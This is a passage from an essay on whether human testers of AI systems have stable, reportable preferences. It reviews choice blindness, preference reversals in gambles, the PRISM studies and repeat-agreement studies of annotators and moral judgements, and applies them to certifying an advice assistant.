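### What people can report about their own judgements

Chang's coffee drinker is an authority on what tastes better to them, but testers may not have the same authority over their approvals, and so may be unable to tell a company what they value. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they mostly infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about what influences what. Their explanation is correct if the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

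In one experiment, people who feared snakes looked at slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up for a slide that announced an electric shock and stayed steady for slides of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were meaningless, but when asked directly, they did not report being any less afraid. In another experiment, participants wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. They then recalled having held the new opinion all along, while a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

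If this is right, Ruth will not mention her wince, because it is not a respectable reason for rejecting advice. She will more likely say that the reply was unhelpful, and believe it. Testers' explanations would then be least reliable about the influences the company most needs to know about.

The evidence is limited because most of it concerns the causes of a reaction, and a person can be wrong about those while being right about what they value. Many of the reviewed studies also rely on finding no significant difference in what people reported, a result that a small or insensitive study can easily produce. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

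Choice blindness seems to give more direct evidence. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still had not detected 70% by the end. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotional tone.

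The basic result has held up. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore, in which participants detected 16.9% of swaps at the time, close to the original 13%. Their preferences also moved towards the faces they had been led to think they chose, but the shift lasted minutes and had gone at a check days or weeks later.

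Later work makes it less clear that people are blind to their own choices. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) used ratings, which are closer to the verdicts in a test. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their own ratings altered by three points. Participants failed to notice the change on nearly 41% of these trials. But when told of the trick and asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one on only 3%. Most had accepted a false rating without adopting it as their own view.

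Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that people often notice a swapped choice but keep quiet. They ran two computer experiments with 64 people, swapping 8 of the 30 choices in the first. Participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything, and many later identified swaps they had not mentioned. They may have kept quiet because they assumed they had pressed the wrong key or hesitated to contradict the experimenter. A wider pupil is a sign of surprise but doesn't prove that someone knew what had gone wrong, and some of the comparisons rest on very few people. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that participants had lost track of what they chose.

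The results also depended strongly on how different the two pictures were. When two options are similar, a person may have no firm preference between them, so accepting the other one is weak evidence about how well they know their own preferences. This matters when a company audits its tests. If a clerk's error turned a tester's rejection of reply B into an approval, and someone asked the tester to explain the approval, a fluent explanation would be weak evidence that the tester had ever approved the reply.

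### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Unlike these experiments, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from an AI system with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that a reply had attributes such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message and the participant scored every reply. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models, scored by 1,396 participants.

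If people know their own priorities, those who put factuality above their other concerns should reward factual replies more than other people do. Researchers who tested this got different results depending on how they measured each reply's factuality.

- A text proxy is a simple feature of the wording. For factuality it was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words.
- A composite combines twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict what participants perceived in the replies.
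- A profile ignores the individual reply and uses other participants' average perception of the model that wrote it.

The average match between priorities and scores was 0.00 with the text proxies, 0.33 with the composites and 0.85 with the profiles. Each figure is the number of extra points, on a 100-point scale, associated with a standard increase in the measured attribute when the participant's relative priority for it is one standard step higher. The difference between proxies and profiles is too large to attribute to chance, but the composites did not clearly differ from either.

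Most of the text proxies were poor measures, and a researcher who had only those proxies would have concluded that people have no idea what they reward. Cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no relation to how safe participants thought a reply was. Someone who values safety and rewards it faithfully would look inconsistent if a program measured safety by counting disclaimers. The same could happen to the advice tester if the company measured kindness by counting sympathetic phrases. A weak match between stated values and verdicts therefore need not mean poor self-knowledge.

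The stronger match doesn't establish good self-knowledge either. The profiles average over many people, so they are less noisy than a measure of one reply, and that alone could strengthen the match. They also closely resemble one another, because models that people find helpful tend to seem factual to them too. To check whether participants were simply rewarding better models, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The match, which was 0.93 when they tested profiles separately, fell to −0.06. So people's priorities track particular attributes, but the effect is small.

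Length, which the survey did not cover, had a much larger effect. A standard increase in length was associated with 5.56 more points. Participants' rankings of the seven attributes in the analysis did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length, but their comments did. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. Testers may therefore be able to report a concrete preference that a list of abstract values leaves out.

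Inferring the weights from the scores instead is also difficult. Chen and colleagues found evidence that people differ stably in how much they reward length and several other features. Yet when they split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low, so the short record is enough to explain the result even if people's values are stable. With about 21 scored replies per person, it would be very hard to tell whether a tester has a definite r.

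## Preference reversals: how the form of the question changes the verdict

Inferring a tester's weights from a few dozen scores is difficult. A researcher can check more directly whether the tester has a definite ranking by asking them to rank the same two options by two different methods. If the tester has one ranking and both methods measure it, the answers should agree apart from random error. In a preference reversal, the option that ranks higher changes systematically with the method.

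### A safe bet and a long shot

The classic demonstration uses a pair of bets. The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

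It is reasonable for a cautious person to prefer the safe bet and for a more adventurous person to prefer the long shot. It is harder to defend the same person choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that many people would do this. They had found earlier that the odds mostly determine which bets people choose, while the sums of money mostly determine the prices people put on them. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the imaginary bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. For six pairs that had no bets in common, the answers were as follows.

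| | Priced safe bet higher | Priced long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. When they chose the safe bet, they reversed themselves by pricing the long shot higher in 83% of cases. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 6%. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose the safe bet. Their preferences averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong) and were just as strong in the pairs where they reversed, so they didn't seem indifferent between the bets.

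The effect was smaller but still clear under other conditions. When 66 students stated the most they would pay for each bet, they reversed after 51% of safe choices and 27% of long-shot choices. In another experiment, 14 students made their decisions one at a time with an experimenter, who reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a final, binding one. They then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. They reversed after 56% of safe choices and 11% of long-shot choices.

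Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino. Both bets in one pair had an expected value of nine chips, worth $2.25, and 87% of the customers who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the other bet.

Economists had reason to doubt these results, because standard economic theory assumes that a person's choices and prices come from the same preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted even though economists ran the sessions, some participants were paid according to their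 decisions, and people could say they were indifferent. In the first experiment, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher about 56% of the time without payment and about 70% of the time when they played for money.

### Errors without a direction

The simplest explanation is that people have a definite ranking and sometimes misreport it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and each task has its own fixed rate of mistakes. In this model the error rates cancel out, and the four percentages in the table give

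p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, reached when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data. The other two experiments gave the same result.

However, the model treats all mistakes alike, and pricing mistakes can be skewed in one direction. A student with no preferences might toss a coin to choose a bet and then name a random price for each bet between zero and its top prize. In a pair where the top prize is $16 for the long shot and $4 for the safe bet, this student would price the long shot higher 87.5% of the time. The average over the six pairs is 86%, close to the real figure of 88%, so this student would produce nearly the same table as the real students.

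The real students weren't answering at random. Random prices for the safe bets would have averaged more than a dollar below expected value, but the students' prices averaged only seven cents below. Their choices also varied with the possible losses. In the experiment with buying prices, they chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did.

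Randomness could still be part of the explanation. Sean Collins and Duncan James argued in 2015 that reversals come from random choice combined with a real difference between ways of responding. In 2017, Graham Loomes and Ganna Pogrebna allowed for random variation and found that people were fairly regular within choice tasks and within pricing tasks, but the two kinds of task seemed to involve different mental processes.

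In an alignment test, the errors in careless ratings do not always average out. A tester who thinks a reply deserves 10 out of 10 can only err downwards, so their average score for it will be too low however many times they rate it. Equally careless choices between two replies avoid this particular bias, because they are not made on a scale with a top score.

### Cycles and overpricing

A reversal might instead mean that the person has no consistent ranking. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.70 and the long shot at $5. If these prices are accurate, they would rather have the long shot than $3.90, and $3.90 than the safe bet. Since they also prefer the safe bet to the long shot, their preferences run in a circle. No reward function can represent such intransitive preferences, because it would have to score the long shot above $3.90, $3.90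 above the safe bet, and the safe bet above the long shot.

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the early 1980s, explains how this could happen. In this theory, people judge an option partly by how they would feel about having turned down the alternative, so the value of the long shot depends on which option it is compared with. If testers judged replies this way, a company could not fix the problem by finding a better question, because no reply would have a value independent of the alternatives.

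In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate cycles from faulty prices. As *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes it, they asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that happened to fall between the prices they had put on the two bets, like the $3.90 above. If the person above prefers $3.90 to the long shot they priced at $5, they have overpriced the long shot compared with their own choices, and their preferences need not form a cycle.

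Only 10% of the reversals were cycles. In the other 90%, people's prices and choices implied different values for the same bet, and in nearly two-thirds of all reversals the person had overpriced the long shot. This is good news for testing, because it suggests that most people who reverse have orderly choices, which a reward function could in principle describe. But "overpriced" means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied, which does not establish that the choices were right.

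The leading explanation for overpricing is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to features of an option that are in the same units as the answer. A $16 prize is already in dollars, so a person naming a price can start from it and adjust downwards. They tend to adjust too little because converting a 67% chance of losing into dollars is hard.

Several results support this. When Slovic and colleagues replaced the money prizes with cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also appeared in choices that involved no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. David Schkade and Eric Johnson tracked what people looked at on a computer screen. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when setting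 prices than when choosing, while the share differed little for those who didn't reverse.

If compatibility is the cause, an alignment test's error is systematic, and its direction depends on the form of the question. A tester asked how many minutes of an expert's time a reply would save may give extra weight to the reply's practical steps, because steps are easy to turn into minutes. The company can reduce the effect by avoiding units that match one quality more closely than another, but it would still need to decide which of the remaining methods to trust.

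### Preferences put together while answering

Slovic concludes, more radically, that people often have no ranking until somebody asks for one, and that they then construct a preference from whatever the question draws their attention to. He borrows an old joke about three baseball umpires from Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best fits the evidence on preferences.

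Much of his case comes from problems other than gambling. In one, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic attributed the difference to prominence. In their account, people who are choosing rely on the most important quality because it gives them a reason that is easy to defend, whereas people who are filling in a number have to trade one quality against another.

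A study of environmental policy found a similar conflict. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them showed this reversal. Slovic suggests that cleaner air offers the nobler reason for a choice, while a computer makes people think of prices.

The advice tester could construct verdicts in the same way. If they regard honesty as the first duty of an adviser, they may apply that principle when choosing between reply A and reply B, and pick A. When asked to score replies from 0 to 10, they may deduct points for harshness. If neither answer reflects an existing preference, the company has to name the question as well as the replies in its certificate, because a different question would have produced a different preference.

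The experiments don't fully establish that people construct their preferences when asked. A person could have a definite ranking that one method measures accurately and another distorts, and might still give the same answers. The case for construction is strongest when neither method seems to distort the ranking more than the other, as in the road safety problem.

### Reversals without a mistake

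Under Levi's treatment of unresolved conflict, a person can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other without either answer being wrong. Suppose someone has not decided how much a long-shot chance of $16 is worth to them. Their commitments leave open any value from $2 to $6 for the long shot and from $3.70 to $3.95 for the safe bet. Either bet is then a reasonable choice, and they may take the safe one just to avoid a likely loss. When they have to name selling prices, they may ask $6 for the long shot and $3.95 for the safe bet to be sure of not selling too cheaply.

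This account implies that reversals should be rarer when people give buying prices rather than selling prices. A cautious buyer would offer the least that each bet might be worth to them, $2 for the long shot and $3.70 for the safe bet, so their prices would agree with their choice. Reversals did become rarer when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, though they remained common. But the researchers' simpler explanation is that people bid less when buying, which would reduce the overpricing of long shots whatever its cause. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above expected value.

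How a company should treat its testers depends on which explanation is right. If a tester has scored a reply too high, the company should correct the score. If the tester's values are unsettled, there is no correct score, and the gap between the tester's answers roughly shows how unsettled those values are.

### One option at a time

People choosing between two options see both together, but people pricing or rating an option often see it alone. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his view of a bet had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". The psychologist Christopher Hsee later showed that seeing options together rather than separately can reverse preferences, even when people give the same kind of answer in both cases.

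In Hsee's best-known example, from 1996, people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, $24 against $20. Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

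Candour may resemble the number of entries in being easier to judge by comparison. Reply A's most useful point is that the sister has never asked for her money back. A tester who reads only reply B may not realise that this point is missing and will find the reply considerate, while a tester who reads only reply A will immediately notice its sharp tone. So ratings of single replies could favour B, and side-by-side choices could favour A.

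It isn't obvious which verdict the company should prefer. Comparing replies helps the tester see what a reply has left out, which is a reason to trust the choice. But the woman who wrote in will receive only one reply, so a separate rating is closer to her experience. Comparison can also exaggerate differences that wouldn't matter to someone who saw only one reply.

### Whether practice would remove the reversals

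Charles Plott, who had helped confirm the effect, later proposed a more optimistic interpretation called the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. If he is right, early answers to an unfamiliar question are poor evidence of what someone values, but later answers should be much better.

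Some market experiments support him. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But reversals persisted in an earlier market experiment by Knez and Smith, in which participants could trade bets with one another.

The penalties can take the form of a money pump. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.90 should be willing to buy the long shot from an experimenter for $6. Because they prefer the safe bet, they will swap the long shot for it, then sell the safe bet back for $3.90. They have lost $2.10 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

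Lichtenstein and Slovic used this argument in interviews with 11 of the 14 students who had played for money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change any and insisted that their original answers were how they really felt. The nine who changed their answers may have discovered what they preferred, but they may also have learned that the experimenter wanted consistent answers. The same doubt applies to the market experiments, since a trader who loses money through inconsistency has a reason to become consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover.

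Testers of AI systems rarely get the kind of feedback Plott had in mind. The person who approves reply B never learns whether the woman went to the wedding, or whether she was glad of the advice a year later. No one trades against the tester's inconsistent ratings. The company could compare each tester's marks with a supervisor's, but this would teach testers to predict the supervisor. It could also show testers their own conflicting verdicts and ask them to reconsider, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did. That would make the forms more consistent but leave open whether the testers had discovered their values or settled them on the spot.

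### Ratings and rankings of AI models

The bets were designed to produce reversals, so they don't show how often ordinary judgements of AI systems depend on the method. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each person held four sets of conversations, on subjects ranging from emotional wellbeing to a controversy in their community. In each set they talked to four anonymous models side by side. One was a standard model, two had received further training on the PRISM preferences, and one had instructions describing the participant.

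After each set, participants ranked the four models and then rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The ranking and the ratings put the same model first in 68.8% of cases, where chance would give 25%. If nobody gave tied ratings, the reported correlation of 0.57 between the two full orders means that about one in five pairs of models switched order. Participants gave both answers within minutes of each other, with the same conversations in front of them.

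Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The model they would pay the most for was also the one they rated highest in 72.3% of cases. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they had explicitly put first in only about 30% to 39% of cases. This mismatch is weak evidence of confused values, because someone may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

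These disagreements may not be preference reversals like those in the bets. Rankings, ratings and subscription prices all put the four models in the same overall order. The two specially trained models had average ratings only about 1.5 points apart, so many participants may have switched between two nearly equal favourites, and much of the disagreement could be random. The method still affected what a developer would have concluded. The ratings showed a small advantage for the model that had learned each participant's individual preferences over the model trained on everyone's preferences together, but the rankings showed no reliable difference between them.

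The order of the transcripts affected simulated testers more than people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play each participant and rank the same transcripts in random order. It chose the first transcript it saw as the best 33.8% of the time and the last only 15.0% of the time. Human participants slightly favoured the last transcript, choosing it 28.6% of the time. GPT-4o picked the participant's own favourite 40.1% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 68.8% rate at which participants matched themselves.

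Participants' general statements of what they wanted were more stable. In 2023 each had written a short description of how an AI model should behave. When the researchers showed them these descriptions about 22 months later, 92.0% agreed that their own still held. When invited to make changes, 46.8% did, mostly small ones. This is encouraging, but people who see their own earlier words may accept them too readily, as participants in choice blindness experiments accepted ratings they had never given. A stable statement also leaves most verdicts open. For example, someone can want an assistant to be "honest and kind" for years without deciding what it should do when it cannot be both.

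### Changing only the question

With real participants, researchers can't usually tell whether a new question has changed the preference or only the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reduced this problem by using a task with a known reward function. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a map. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained a point for each coin and 50 points for reaching its destination.

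A participant who knows exactly how points are awarded could reasonably prefer either of two routes, depending on how they interpret the question. Suppose one route makes three moves and collects two coins, for a total of −1, but leaves the vehicle 12 moves from the destination. Another makes three moves and collects nothing, for a total of −3, but ends one move away. The first route has earned more points so far, but the second shows better driving, because heading straight for the destination would then bring its total to 46, compared with 37 for the first.

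Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer participants towards a particular way of comparing. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, and so did training them. But in a follow-up, training in one of the ways of comparing did not carry over to a new task, possibly because the training had tired the participants. A third experiment changed only the wording of the question. The new wording also moved preferences in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some ways of comparing and in some settings.

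The results concern vehicle routes, not advice. The researchers note that most training of language models uses single replies, for which these ways of comparing largely coincide. They diverge in long conversations. A tester who reads 20 exchanges between the assistant and the angry sister could judge how helpful the exchanges were in themselves, or whether they left her in a good position to deal with her brother. Unless the form specifies which to judge, two testers with identical values may give opposite verdicts.

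### A pass by choice and a fail by rating

Suppose the company wants to certify that its new assistant gives better advice than its old one. The new assistant is more candid and the old one is kinder. The company collects a reply from each to the same 200 messages and decides in advance that the new assistant must beat the old one on at least 60% of them. It then runs two tests with the same tester. In the choice test, the tester sees both replies together and picks the better one. In the rating test, the tester sees the two replies on different days and scores each from 0 to 10. The reply with the higher score wins.

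When the tester compares two replies, they notice what the kinder one has missed and give candour twice the weight of kindness. When they read a reply alone, they mostly notice its tone and give kindness twice the weight of candour. In the wedding case, reply A scores 9 for candour and 3 for kindness, and reply B scores 6 for each. A therefore wins the choice test by 21 (2 × 9 + 3) to 18 (2 × 6 + 6). For the rating, the tester takes a weighted average, which gives A (9 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 5 and B (6 + 2 × 6) / 3 = 6, so B gets the higher rating.

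| Kind of message | Number | Winner by choice | Winner by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reply is at least as good on both qualities and better on one | 70 | New | New |
| Qualities conflict, as in the wedding case | 80 | New | Old |
| Old reply is at least as good on both qualities and better on one | 50 | Old | Old |
| Share won by the new assistant | | 75% | 35% |

The new assistant passes easily by choice, with 75%, but fails badly by rating, with 35%. Both tests measure which assistant gave the better reply, so the reversal isn't explained by choices being relative and ratings absolute. A larger test wouldn't help, because 2,000 messages in the same proportions would give the same percentages.

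The result depends on more of the disagreements going one way than the other. If 62 of the 200 verdicts differed between the tests, about the same share as in PRISM-X, but 31 changed in each direction, the new assistant would win on 150 messages in both tests. The company would see the same pass rate twice. It would have to compare the two tests message by message to find that the tester had contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the messages.

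Which result is wrong depends on the tester's values. The rating test has produced a false fail if the tester would, on reflection, give candour twice the weight of kindness, and the choice test has produced a false pass if they would do the reverse. If they have never decided how to weigh the two, their values don't determine whether the new assistant reaches 60%. A company that ran both tests could publish the 75% alone, and every number in its report would be accurate. Together, the two tests support a weaker claim, that this tester favours the new assistant's reply on 70 messages and the old one's on 50, whichever way the company asks.

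## How often one tester judges the same case differently

In the choice and rating tests, the company changed the question. It could also keep the question the same and ask the tester to mark the same 200 replies again a few weeks later. The share that get the same mark both times is the tester's repeat agreement. Few researchers measure it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. Very few of the people who work with labelled data interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said they measured it.

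### Who should get the kidney

The most detailed evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers varied their layout to make them harder to recognise.

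In the larger of two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time for three easy pairs of patients and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time for all six pairs.

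Haste doesn't explain the changed answers well. For the pair just described, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. After each choice, a window showed which patient would receive the kidney and let people go back. They did so in fewer than 2% of trials, so they rarely noticed a slip.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, held about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. They did so less often when seven of the patients' eight details favoured one patient, and more often when the details that differed were evenly split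 between the two.

A departure rate of 20% is higher than it sounds, because a person's usual answer is just the one they gave more often. Someone who judged a case six times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

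The people who came back for three sessions were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so the full group may have changed their answers more often. But the participants were members of the public deciding about invented patients, and transplant doctors might change their answers less often.

### Changing an answer and changing the rule

Keswani and colleagues distinguish response instability, which is how often a person's answer to the same pair changes, from model instability, which is how much their way of deciding changes. An advice tester who weights candour only slightly more than kindness may give different answers about the brother's wedding without changing either weight. Another tester may go from weighting candour twice as heavily as kindness to doing the reverse. This second tester will switch from reply A to reply B, but their verdicts won't change on any message where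 one reply is both more candid and kinder.

To measure model instability, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in a session. They checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients, allowing for agreement by chance. Agreement was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart.

Sixty answers are few enough that two fitted models can differ even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by inventing a rule and applying it without exception to the pairs their participants had seen. Models fitted to the rule's answers from different sessions agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs, while models fitted to real participants' answers agreed on 79.6%. If the invented rule was about as easy to learn as a real person's, more than half of the apparent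 change in participants came from the fitting.

Changes of both kinds make a person harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both ways than for people who were steady in both. Part of this difference comes from inconsistency in the test answers themselves. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a network that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

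In three of the four sessions the researchers trained on, the error rate for people who were unsteady in both ways rose with the number of comparisons since training. Random error at a constant rate would not produce this rise, so either these people's priorities were drifting or they were getting more careless.

Keswani and colleagues also argue that the changed answers are not just "random noise", because people changed them more often on pairs they found difficult. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone with fixed values and random error, because choices vary more when the two options are close in value. So the link with difficulty can't show that anyone's values were changing.

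Testers are least likely to repeat their verdicts on close calls, which is a problem because the company needs those cases to learn how a tester weighs kindness against candor. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. When one reply is both kinder and more candid, the tester's choice doesn't show how much weight they give each quality.

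### Labels and chat replies

Repeat agreement is similar in less dramatic tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 texts in each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. Repeat agreement was 74.2% overall, ranging from 69.2% for judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective to 80.5% for a grammatical task about whether a word refers to anything. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures describe hard cases. Every annotator's repeat agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people did not cause the result. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) reported a similar figure, 74.5%, from an earlier experiment on hate speech.

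People can be much more consistent when they only have to describe something. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. Judging similarity doesn't require weighing one value against another.

The study closest to an alignment test is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had access to some of the participant's personal memories for only one of the replies. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%).

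| First judgement | Same reply preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

Strong preferences were more likely to recur, though about a quarter did not. With so few judgements, the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The 24 changed judgements may not all be reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences. That gives them a cleaner standard, but a company that did the same would have no evidence about cases where its tester had only a slight preference.

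### Answers without opinions

Some people may change their answers because they had no opinion to begin with. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated from one survey to the next. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People may give them to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey results change markedly when "I don't know" is an option, but the advice tester's form doesn't offer it.

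Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. They sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each.

- A non-attitude reflects no preference at all. Developers should discard it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference depends on whatever the person noticed while answering. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
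- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread reply. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, even if it is not fully settled. Developers can train on it.

To illustrate the four kinds, the researchers looked in PRISM for cases where the same person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In one, a participant who wrote "Hello" scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

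These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude, whereas all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to those categories. A simpler explanation for the greeting scores may be that PRISM participants often scored several replies together, so a plain greeting might get 10 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a poor one.

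The paper counts a pair of similar cases as inconsistent if one person's two scores differ by at least 15 points. Overall, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Neither rate measures how consistently a person scores the same case twice. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the message was the same but the replies were different, so the participant may have liked one reply more. A wider search of PRISM in the paper's appendix found 54.9% of pairs inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are chosen.

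The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem, because in four of its seven pairs of prompts the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the direction they expected. The other three pairs are better evidence because their prompts made the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

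### Removing the inconsistent annotators

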